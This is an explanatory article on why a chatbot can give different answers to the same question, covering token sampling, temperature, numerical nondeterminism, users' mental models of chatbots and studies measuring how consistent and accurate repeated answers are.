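# Explaining to non-expert users that a chatbot's answer is one of many it could have given

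## Why can the same question get a different answer?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a statistical model trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. Researchers call one complete answer a sample. The output distribution is the set of answers that a model could give to an input, each with its probability.

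A person who asks a question once sees only one of the answers the chatbot could have given. To make users aware of the others, designers and researchers have tried showing a few answers side by side, marking how much repeated answers agree, having the chatbot state how sure it is, and explaining the randomness. Whether any of these methods helps depends partly on what causes the answers to vary.

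Someone might ask a chatbot on Monday whether tomatoes should go in the fridge and get the answer no, because cold dulls the flavour. If they type the same words into a new conversation on Tuesday, the answer might be yes, because tomatoes keep longer there. This can happen without any change to the model or its settings, because the same calculation can produce either answer.

### From scores to a word

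At every step, the model takes in the text so far: the question, any hidden instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, the earlier conversation, and any part of the answer already written. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, explains how these scores lead to an answer. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one. Software called the decoder picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then scores its whole vocabulary again using the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends.

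For a token *i* with score *z<sub>i</sub>*, softmax gives the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Suppose that only three tokens are in the running as the first word of the tomato answer: "No" with a score of 2, "Yes" with a score of 1, and "Only" (as in "Only once they are ripe") with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the formula raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score. That gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each number by the total gives about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature doubles the scores before the exponential, to 4, 2 and 0, and the leader pulls away.

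| Temperature | "No" (score 2) | "Yes" (score 1) | "Only" (score 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 101%.) The rows use the same model scores at different temperatures. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top-scoring token. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software usually picks the top-scoring token every time. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

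To make the draw, the computer generates a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.67 selects "No", one from 0.67 up to 0.91 selects "Yes", and the rest select "Only", so about one asker in four gets a "Yes". The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly from the same starting value. Hydari and Iqbal stress that sampled text is therefore reproducible in principle, if an engineer can fix the starting value, the model, the input and the computing conditions all at once.

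The first draw strongly affects the rest of the answer. The model scores every later token as a continuation of the text so far, so it is likely to give reasons for refrigerating tomatoes after "Yes" and reasons against it after "No". Either answer reads as coherent, justified advice, and nothing in it shows that the first word was drawn at random.

Models that reason before they answer work the same way. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the reasoning is also a sequence of generated tokens, so sampling acts on a longer sequence. The token choice that decides the answer may occur in reasoning text that the user never opens.

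### From tokens to whole answers

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p(\text{token}_1 \mid \text{question}) \times p(\text{token}_2 \mid \text{question}, \text{token}_1) \times \dots$$

Suppose that "Yes" continues half the time as "Yes, they keep longer there" and half the time as "Yes, but only once they are ripe", while "No" and "Only" each have a single continuation. The output distribution then contains four answers: the "No" answer (about 67%), the two "Yes" answers (about 12% each) and the "Only" answer (about 9%). "Yes, but only once they are ripe" and "Only once they are ripe" give the same advice in different words, so grouping the answers by what they recommend leaves three: keep the tomatoes out (67%), refrigerate them once ripe (21%), or refrigerate them regardless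 (12%).

A real output distribution is too large to write out like this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible sequences of just 20 tokens. Nearly all have a negligible probability, but enough remain that a long answer is rarely repeated word for word. Even if each draw in a 400-token answer had a 99% chance of picking the top-ranked token, the whole text would match the greedy version less than 2% of the time. Some difference in wording is therefore almost certain and means very little by itself, so the user needs to know whether the substance changed.

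It is hard to tell from the probabilities whether a different word would have changed an answer's meaning. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a tool that displays these probabilities and tries it on a question about an essay by the novelist Italo Calvino. Five runs of the same question on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model several generations old, shared on average only 42% of their words. At one point in a Gemini answer, the leading candidates for the next token were "the" at 15%, "through" at 14%, "in" at 13% and "concerning" at 12%, and the model sampled "concerning". In Berry's reading, "through" would have led to roughly the same meaning, while "the", with almost the same probability, would have opened a different grammatical structure and changed the shape of the argument. Berry warns that a spread of probability at one token may mark a real change in the argument or an arbitrary choice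 among near-synonyms, and that a human reader has to work out which. The same warning applies to any interface that highlights low-probability words as a sign of doubt.

### What still varies at temperature 0

Answers can still vary at a temperature of 0, so the draw is not the only cause of variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test that shows this. An openly available model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference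 was only in wording, but the texts diverged from there.

This happens because computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, if a computer adds 10<sup>20</sup> to 0.1 and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it returns 0 because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A chatbot's servers process many people's requests together in batches, and the software chooses an order of additions to suit the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The same question can therefore get very slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

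This usually changes nothing, because the most likely token stays the same. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical shift can swap them, and the rest of the text can then diverge. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports measurements of the effect on token probabilities across several models and types of chip. The effect was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model's scores had left the choice open.

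He and colleagues also wrote replacement routines that keep the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical, but a test workload that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same approach into SGLang, a program for running models on servers, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) mentions that such programs have begun to adopt it. However, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still treats variation at temperature 0 as part of everyday use and large enough to upset benchmark results. Temperature 0 greatly narrows the range of likely answers but doesn't reliably reduce it to one.

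### When the input has changed

When a chatbot samples its answers, asking the same question twice can produce two different draws from the same output distribution. Often, however, the second answer comes from a different distribution because the question had different text around it or went to a different model. The two cases look the same to the user.

A case from John D. Cook's blog shows how hard it is to tell why two answers differ. Two colleagues wanted to know whether a developer could make OpenAI's models reason for longer by changing the request. One asked ChatGPT and got a no. The other asked essentially the same thing and got a yes, with the name of the interface to use. The contradiction could have come from sampling, the slightly different wording, the instructions that each had stored in their account, or their earlier conversations. One pair of answers isn't enough to tell.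 The colleagues would have had to ask each version of the question many times and compare the two sets of answers.

Berry's figures on wording show why repeating the same question matters. The unchanged Calvino question, run five times, gave answers with an average overlap of 42%. Adding "please" produced an answer that shared 35% of its words with the original one, and adding a full stop produced one that shared 33%. If the tool computes the two overlaps in the same way, most of the apparent effect of these changes is ordinary sampling variation. The rest could also be chance, because each variant was run only once.

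The input can also change in ways the user doesn't see. A chatbot with a memory feature may add stored facts about the user to the model's input, and a long conversation adds everything said in it so far. Two people who type the same sentence may therefore send the model quite different inputs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in such cases the request has not really been repeated. Live web search can also change the input, because pages change between searches. Sampling can affect the search too, since the model writes its own query token by token. A different token can lead to different pages and therefore a different answer.

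Finally, the model itself may have changed. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI updated the pointer that developers use to reach the latest model in ChatGPT's paid plans, and recorded the change publicly. But Berry notes that providers also routinely adjust models, filters and routing without publishing full details, so a model can behave differently under the same name.

Some questions have a narrow output distribution and others a wide one. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) traces the uncertainty in a chatbot's answers to three sources. Outcome variability is unpredictability in the world. For example, a drive across Manhattan takes 20 minutes on one day and 45 on another, so the best answer is a range. Model uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, as when someone asks a model trained in 2023 about a 2024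 car. Prompt ambiguity comes from the question itself, such as a request for a car's fuel economy that doesn't specify city or highway driving.

The term "outcome variability" refers to variation in travel times, not to variation in a chatbot's answers from one run to the next. A model could output "20 to 45 minutes" every time and still describe that variability accurately.

The team tested its scheme on GPT-3.5, partly by drawing 25 answers to each of a set of questions about vehicles and journeys. When a question about cargo space did not say whether the rear seats were up or down, the answers often clustered around more than one figure. Answers about the length of a well-documented car tended to cluster tightly around one figure, while answers about a car that does not exist were spread widely, with no figure clearly favored. These were a few constructed scenarios on one old model, and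 the team expects real questions to mix the three kinds. Still, the scheme suggests that the right response to varying answers depends on their cause: a chatbot should ask a clarifying question when the user's question is ambiguous, and admit that it doesn't know or run a search when it lacks the knowledge.

### Why chatbots sample, and who can turn it down

A company could run its chatbot at temperature 0 and accept the small numerical variations that remain. One reason not to is the quality of the text. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, can get stuck repeating itself. Unrestricted sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely token, so many systems exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* and discards the others. With *p* at 0.9, the tomato example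 would keep "No" and "Yes", which together have 91%, drop "Only", and rescale the remaining two to 73% and 27%.

The other reason is that people often want variety. Someone who dislikes a list of café names and asks again in a new conversation hopes for new names, but greedy decoding would produce much the same list. No single list is the correct one here, and the user wants the variety in the model's output distribution.

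When a factual question has exactly one right answer and two samples disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a person who saw only one can't know whether it was right. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this, because it can make a wrong answer consistent. Suppose a model is choosing between two dates in a single draw, with a 60% probability on the right one and 40% on the wrong one. Greedy decoding will give the right date every time. If the percentages are swapped, it will give the wrong date every time, whereas sampling would give the right one 40% of the time.

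Developers are losing the ability to set the temperature of the strongest models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells them to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning, and two of the company's models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, always use reasoning. The same rule applies to the token probabilities that a tool like Berry's needs. Anthropic's models have changed similarly. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists the removal of temperature among the changes in Claude Opus 4.7. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, Amazon's hosted version of that model accepts only a temperature of 1.0. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to models, documents that Fable 5.1 rejects any value other than 1.0 with an error. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still mention requests with other temperatures for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

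All of these are interfaces for programmers. A person in a chat window has less precise options, such as rewording the question, editing the stored instructions, starting a new conversation or asking again. None of them sets the temperature, and only asking again, with everything else unchanged, shows a little of the output distribution.

### Acting on one answer

How much harm the variation does depends on what people do with the answer they get. Reliance means acting on an AI's answer, which many people might do even if they say they distrust chatbots. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Error detection is the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, and researchers have to look at wrong and right answers separately to measure it.

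Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions about train times and gets eight right. Ana acts on all ten answers, so she overrelies twice, never underrelies and detects no errors. Ben has read a warning that chatbots are unreliable, and he ignores every second answer, which happens to remove four right answers and one wrong one. He overrelies half as often as Ana, but he rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, 50%, so he is no better than she is at telling them apart. Chloe looks up the times that seem odd to her and rejects both wrong answers and one right one. That is 100% of the wrong answers and about 13% of the right ones, and she is the only one of the three who has detected errors. If researchers counted only the wrong answers people acted on, they would judge Ben's warning a success, even though he acts on only four correct answers, compared with Ana's eight.

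## What do ordinary users think happens when they ask a question?

Whether someone treats a chatbot's answers as Ana does or as Chloe does may depend on what they think the chatbot is doing. A person's idea of how a system works is called a mental model, and they use it to predict what the system will do and to explain what it has done. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a filing cabinet of stored answers has little reason to ask it the same question twice, because they would expect the same answer.

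In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the research firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it responds to a question. They weighted the sample to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, and released the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses the results. The largest group, 45%, thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28% picked the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

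In both the database and the script, the answer exists before anyone asks for it. Together, those options drew 66% of respondents. If their choices are taken literally, about two in three American adults described a machine that should give the same answer every time.

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% choosing the database. This is a little surprising, because they did do better on a separate question about how AI learns to write. Among all respondents to that question, 39% knew that AI learns from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Perhaps people learn about the training text from the news, but can't see how a reply is produced because a generated answer would look the same on the screen as a retrieved one.

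People still rate their own knowledge fairly highly. In a US survey in autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that majorities claimed a basic understanding or a working knowledge of AI, though few called themselves experts. The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show that the same people were overconfident. But they suggest that asking people how well they understand AI is a poor way to measure their understanding.

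The database answer also has some truth in it. Many chatbots can now search the web before they reply, and a user who sees one list the pages it visited is right to think that it looked something up, although the chatbot still composes its reply token by token after the search. The idea that people typed in the answers has some basis too, because companies train their models partly on example answers that people wrote for the purpose. The database idea also fits everyday language. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 people in the US, 60% had used AI to "look up the answer to a question", well ahead of the next most common use. The wording is YouGov's, but most people would probably find it a natural description of what they were doing.

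The wording of answers may reinforce the impression that a chatbot looks them up, since an answer that begins "Research suggests" reads as if it came from a source, whether or not there was one. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined a large collection of real chatbot conversations and detected phrases invoking research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the relevant answers. Only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Their detector was rough, and a small manual check suggested that the true share of answers with such phrases was nearer 21%. The records may also leave out sources that users saw on screen.

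### What the survey question leaves out

The Searchlight question measures whether people can recognize a description of how a chatbot writes. Someone could get it right and still expect the chatbot to give the same answer every time.

Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 regular users for *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* and asked them to explain how chatbots find information. One described the system as a statistical machine that would "predict the most likely outcome to my request". That person would have answered the Searchlight question correctly, but the description leaves out the random draw. It fits greedy decoding, in which the machine always produces the most likely outcome, so the same request should always produce the same answer.

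Another participant liked to explain chatbots to friends by comparing them to autocomplete, but this comparison has the same gap. A phone keyboard shows a few likely next words, and the person typing chooses one. In a chatbot, the software chooses the word, partly at random, and the user never sees the other options.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, a conceptual analysis with no data of its own, the psychologist Lin (2026) sorts common errors about these systems by the distinctions they blur. One is the distinction between the distribution a model has learned and a particular sample from it. Lin applies it to the claim that chatbots produce "the average of the internet". A model learns a range of possible continuations, some of them rare, and bland output comes largely from how companies set up and prompt their products. A person who thinks of answers as averages has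 no reason to expect a different answer when they repeat a question, because a fixed body of text has only one average.

None of the studies cited here measures whether people expect a repeated question to bring the same answer. The phrasing of almost every long answer changes, so someone who expects new words but identical advice could say "no" to "Would you get the same answer?" A better survey question would describe two people who type the same question into new conversations with the same chatbot, and then offer three outcomes: identical text, different text with the same advice, or possibly different advice. Only those who choose the last understand that the advice itself could change, which is what matters to someone about to act on a single answer.

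Researchers studying mental models can remove the variation in a chatbot's answers before participants have a chance to comment on it. In *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people book a hotel through ChatGPT and Gemini. Participants in three pilot sessions kept getting inconsistent responses, partly because each of them phrased the request differently. The researchers therefore tested several prompts and gave the 21 participants in the main study ones that produced fairly stable results. This made sense for a study of where people think their personal data goes, but it also gave participants less reason to wonder why a chatbot might answer differently next time.

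### People hold several explanations at once

The Searchlight percentages reflect one answer per person, but in conversation people mix the options. One participant in the study by Degachi and colleagues had heard that a chatbot calculates the probability of the next word from its training data, but then described it as taking the question, finding matching resources "in this database" and assembling a response from them.

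The researchers recruited the 16 participants through their own networks. Most had a master's degree, nearly all of those who gave their field worked in design or computer science, and on average they rated their technical knowledge at about 8 out of 10. They thought aloud during four search tasks, such as identifying a mushroom or finding a substitute for a recipe ingredient, and were interviewed before and after. Almost all could correctly say that a large language model learns from data taken from the internet, but 11 were unclear about how the data, the model and their own question combined to produce an answer. The word "database" came up most when they talked about a particular search.

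The participants did notice that answers were inconsistent, and they dealt with it by searching the web, trying again, comparing several chatbots or questioning the chatbot about its reply. One had seen a "huge difference" between responses when using a chatbot at night, and wondered whether traffic on the site was responsible. This idea has some basis, since the test by He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that the number of people using a service can slightly alter a model's calculations. But sampling produces different answers at any hour, so comparing two sessions at different times can't show whether traffic was the cause.

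Degachi and colleagues also tried showing people more of what the system was doing, using four versions of a search chatbot. The first gave only the answer. The second added links to sources, the third added the rewritten search query, and the fourth added a note on whether the response appeared in the source documents. People liked the links, but only three participants, who already knew more than the rest, inferred from them that the chatbot had searched online. Average satisfaction fell from 5.0 out of 7 with the first version to 3.4 with the third, then rose to 4.3 with the fourth. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so fatigue or growing suspicion could explain some of the change. Still, the study gives little evidence that people will work out how a chatbot functions if the interface shows them more.

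Six of the 16 participants compared chatbots to people, including junior assistants, experts and salesmen. Some thought a chatbot wanted to please them and oversold its abilities. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, suggest that evolution may have made people too quick to detect minds, because it was safer for our ancestors to assume that a rustle in the leaves was a lion than to assume it was nothing. The tendency extends to image generators. For *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, Di Lodovico (2025) interviewed 20 people about pictures that Stable Diffusion had made for them, and they ascribed a variety of mental states to it.

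How people explain a strange answer seems to depend on their experience. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people interact with ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old, until it produced meaningless replies, and then interviewed them. Participants with a computer science background or a lot of practice with language models attributed the nonsense to an error, while novices saw the model as acting of its own accord. For some, the polite and soothing assistant came to seem alien, or like a human-like being that might be hostile to people.

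Those replies were so obviously broken that a novice would know at once that something had happened. A person who gets "no" about tomatoes on Monday and "yes" on Tuesday may not notice the change, and even if they do, neither answer looks like a malfunction. The findings of Rapp and colleagues therefore show the kinds of explanation people give when a chatbot surprises them, but not how often they would give them in the tomato case.

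Researchers often call such home-made explanations folk theories. Li, Kim and Lou used focus groups to study where they come from in *Into the black box* (2026). Laypeople built them by interpreting terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", by drawing conclusions from their own sessions with chatbots, and by comparing chatbots to familiar objects. Each of these could hide the randomness. Someone who thinks "machine learning" means that the chatbot is always learning can explain a changed answer by assuming it has learned something since. And in their own sessions, people see only one answer to most questions, because they have no reason to ask again.

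### What each mental model implies about asking twice

None of these studies tested what people with different mental models expect when they repeat a question, but those expectations follow fairly directly from the models. The table covers the case where a person repeats the question in the same words in a new conversation.

| The person pictures the chatbot as | A repeated question should bring | A changed answer would mean that |
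| --- | --- | --- |
| A database | The same answer | Someone updated the entry, or the system fetched the wrong one |
| A search engine | Much the same answer, until the web changes | New pages appeared or the ranking changed |
| A script | The same set reply | The company rewrote the script, or the question set off another part of it |
| A human-like mind | The same opinion in fresh words | It changed its mind, learned something, was careless or was lying |
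| A predictor that always picks the likeliest word | The same text | The model or its hidden input changed |
| A predictor that draws words according to their probabilities | Different text, and sometimes different advice | Perhaps nothing changed, and this was another draw |

The last row is the only view in which an answer can change when nothing else has. Users who hold any of the other views will look for a cause when an answer changes. Sometimes there is one, since web pages, models and stored instructions do change. It becomes a problem when users see a cause that doesn't exist and act on it.

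If the chatbot's two answers about tomatoes are samples from the same output distribution, Tuesday's is no more likely to be right than Monday's. But users may have a reason to prefer Tuesday's answer, depending on how they picture the chatbot. Someone who thinks of a database may conclude that the entry has been corrected since Monday. Someone who imagines a search engine may think that the second answer draws on newer pages, and someone who imagines a mind may think that it has reconsidered.

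The same mental models could also make people trust a chatbot too little when its answers vary. Someone who thinks of it as a database may take contradictory answers as a sign that it is broken, and someone who thinks of it as an adviser may stop listening after catching it in a contradiction. One respondent to the survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) had spotted false answers because they were "inconsistent or simply wrong". Inferring an error from inconsistency is sound when a question has one correct answer, but not when someone wants café names or is choosing between two reasonable ways of storing tomatoes.

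Users who do understand sampling know that answers can differ, so they could dismiss a contradiction as randomness even when it's a sign that the model lacks the relevant fact. They have a reason to ask for a second answer, but they may not know what to conclude if it disagrees with the first.

### How people question answers in practice

Real conversations show what users do when an answer doesn't satisfy them. Biswas and Lin analyzed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations, which ran up to 2025, came from one collection of chats that people had shared publicly and another of chats that users had agreed to let researchers use. An AI model labeled the users' messages. It counted a message as checking if the user asked for a source, reasons or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction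 or an alternative.

In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to something they could have checked. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these pairs (30.3% in the publicly shared chats and 25.2% in the other collection) and carried on without visible objection in the rest. So people question chatbots fairly often, at least when they reply. The study left out answers that got no reply, and it can't count people who believe an answer and close the window, or people who check it elsewhere.

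Users questioned answers more in some conversations than in others. Biswas and Lin looked separately at 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant replies. In the most skeptical tenth, users questioned more than 70% of the answers they engaged with. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were the most likely to be in that group, at 14.0%, followed by those that began with a search for information, at 12.4%, while conversations about writing were at only 5.2%. This seems reasonable, since users can tell when code fails to run, but whether a paragraph is dull is a matter of taste.

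After challenging an answer, users challenged the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting an answer. Most of this difference exists because some conversations contain more disputes throughout, whether due to the user, the task or a poor run of answers. When the order of the replies within each conversation was shuffled, about three-quarters of the difference remained, so only a small part comes from one challenge leading to the next.

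The labels have no category for asking the same question again, so the study can't show how often people look for a second sample. Asking "Are you sure?" differs from repeating the question, though it may feel the same, because the model's input now contains its first answer and the user's doubt. The reply therefore comes from a different output distribution. "Are you sure?" is a natural question to ask a person, who can consult their memory and report how certain they feel. A user who thinks of the chatbot as human-like would expect the question to work the same way.

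Rewording the question is another common response, and it also hides the randomness. Degachi and colleagues classed 25 of their participants' 133 queries as attempts to repair a failed exchange. In 15 of those, the user rephrased a question that the chatbot had not answered. If the chatbot then gives a better answer, the user will probably credit the new wording, even though the old wording might have done just as well on a second try.

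*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. Students who revised their prompts or asked for clarification more often were more likely to stop using it, which suggests that this kind of work can put people off. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of greater use afterwards among everything the study measured, including the completion of tasks. The sample is small and the chatbot was an early one, but the findings suggest why users find it hard to stop thinking of a chatbot as human-like. When a user objects and the chatbot apologizes and gives a new answer, the exchange looks like a person admitting a mistake, and nothing in it suggests that the first answer might have come out differently.

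### Does a wrong mental model lead to overreliance?

Mishra argues, but doesn't test, that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts are likely to trust it more than they should. The idea is plausible, and people often give it as the reason for wanting to correct the belief that chatbots look up answers in a database. The survey questions in the analysis cover what people believe about chatbots, but not whether they accept wrong answers.

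The argument also needs a step from believing an answer was looked up to trusting it. The survey option mentioned an exact answer in a database, but not whether anyone had verified the contents. People know that databases can be out of date and that search engines can return nonsense. How much someone trusts a looked-up answer presumably depends on who they think put it there.

The hotel study offers some evidence that knowing a person's mental model may not be enough to predict what they will do. Wang and colleagues asked participants to draw where their data went, and four of them regarded Gemini and Google as the same thing. One wasn't especially worried about giving Gemini payment details, because Google was a familiar company. Another refused to, because of Google's record on privacy. They shared a mental model of the system but responded differently because they held different opinions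 of the company behind it. Their decision was about privacy rather than whether an answer was correct, so the parallel is loose.

Users' mental models of chatbots affect some of their behavior. Degachi and colleagues' participants started new chats when a conversation got stuck, because they believed the chatbot was drawing on what they had said earlier. In their focus groups, Li and colleagues also found that folk theories shaped people's strategies for using chatbots. But we lack evidence that a particular mental model makes people accept more wrong answers.

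The search study even points mildly in the opposite direction. Its participants talked about databases and often couldn't explain how an answer was produced, which by Mishra's argument should have made them too trusting. Yet they expressed trust and distrust about equally often, their distrust was stronger, and they put a lot of effort into checking. Degachi and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which people relied too heavily on AI search. Degachi's participants were highly educated, knew that researchers were watching and had to decide, among other things, whether a mushroom was poisonous. Any of these could have made them more careful than they are at home.

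Larger surveys show that general attitudes to AI are only loosely connected to its use. In a US poll from March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, while 51% said they used AI for research. These findings don't necessarily conflict, although the pollsters called them a contradiction. People can consult a source they distrust and check what it tells them, or they can doubt the answer and act on it anyway. A poll about trust doesn't distinguish between these behaviors.

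Knowing that chatbots make things up doesn't always change how much people trust them. Around the turn of 2025, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people recruited through a university, LinkedIn and email, most of them in Germany or Switzerland. Of those who used chatbots, 82% had heard of hallucinations, the usual term for false but plausible statements by a language model. In the Searchlight survey, only 51% of Americans knew what the term meant, but the European respondents weren't representative of the public. When the researchers asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight drop and 31% a large one. "No change" covers people who had been skeptical from the start as well as people who didn't mind. Several said their trust depended on the stakes. One trusted the answers completely when it was fine to be wrong and 70 to 80% when it wasn't, which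 isn't a judgment about whether any particular answer is correct.

To test the link properly, researchers would have to find out what people believe, then watch what they do with answers the researchers already know to be right or wrong. They would also have to count right and wrong answers separately, since people with the correct mental model might just reject more of both, as Ben did after reading a warning.

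Even if these people were better at detecting errors, their mental model might not be the reason. In the Searchlight survey, college graduates were more likely to know how AI learns to write, and they may also know more about the subjects the chatbot gets wrong. Someone might spot a false date because they studied history rather than because they understand language models. Separating the effects of these two kinds of knowledge would take an experiment that gives a randomly chosen group a better account of how chatbots answer, then compares which answers they and the other participants accept.

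## How often do repeated answers differ, and does agreement mean they are right?

If a chatbot gives the same answer twice, a user may take the second as confirmation of the first. How much it confirms depends on how likely the model was to give each possible answer. Suppose someone asks when the bridge in their town opened, and the model can answer with year A, B or C, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Two sampled answers are both A 49% of the time, both B 4% of the time and both C 1% of the time, so they agree 54% of the time and disagree 46% of the time. Three sampled answers all agree 35% of the time.

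These figures are the same whichever year is right. About 97% of the matching trios consist of three As, so three matching answers are almost always correct if the bridge opened in year A and almost always wrong if it opened in year B. Someone who doesn't know the year can't tell which is the case. Agreement is useful evidence only if wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones, and researchers have to find that out by asking models the same questions many times.

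### How often the answer changes

In October 2023, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues tested three chatbots linked to search engines (Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat) for *Stochastic lies* (2024). They entered each of 28 prompts about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine four times per chatbot and compared the replies with answers set by three experts. Accuracy could vary by more than 50% between runs of the same chatbot. All three chatbots consistently rejected the claim that Ukraine had developed biological weapons to attack Russia, but their figures for Russian soldiers killed ranged from 34,000 to 300,000. The researchers thought sampling was the most likely cause of the variation, though they couldn't rule out personalization. Changing search results may also have contributed.

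True-or-false questions make changes easier to count. In *Unstable Intelligence*, a study led from Washington State University, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times, in the same words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. GPT-5 mini judged about 73% of the hypotheses correctly all ten times and another 13.9% wrongly all ten times, so it gave ten identical verdicts on 86.8% and a mixture on the other 13.2%. Cicek said, "There were several cases where there were five true, five false." SciTechDaily reported that the results were consistent in about 73% of cases, but that figure leaves out the hypotheses that GPT-5 mini consistently judged wrongly.

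Ten matching verdicts were only slightly more reliable than a single verdict. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 80% for all verdicts together. Disagreement was a useful warning, because only about half of the individual verdicts were right on the hypotheses with mixed verdicts.

A chatbot's overall score can stay steady while many of its answers change. *Performance of large language models* reports that GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% on each of five attempts at a 335-question practice exam in radiation and cancer biology. It changed 21% to 33% of its answers from one attempt to the next, and about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

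Consistency also depends on the form of the question. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* compares answers across separate sessions for four models, including ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash. On single-choice questions about thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, the models were consistent 93% to 95% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, they were consistent 72% to 84% of the time, presumably because several options can be right, so two answers can differ in more ways.

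With health advice, the changes that matter most are those that would lead a patient to act differently. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about lungs and breathing through their public web pages (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). They asked each question twice, in separate conversations, and doctors judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. The clinical response changed on 9 questions for ChatGPT-5.5 (94.0% consistent), 16 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (89.3%) and 23 for Grok 4.1 (84.7%). The two rounds were about ten days apart, and the companies could have altered the models in between, so sampling may not explain all of the changes.

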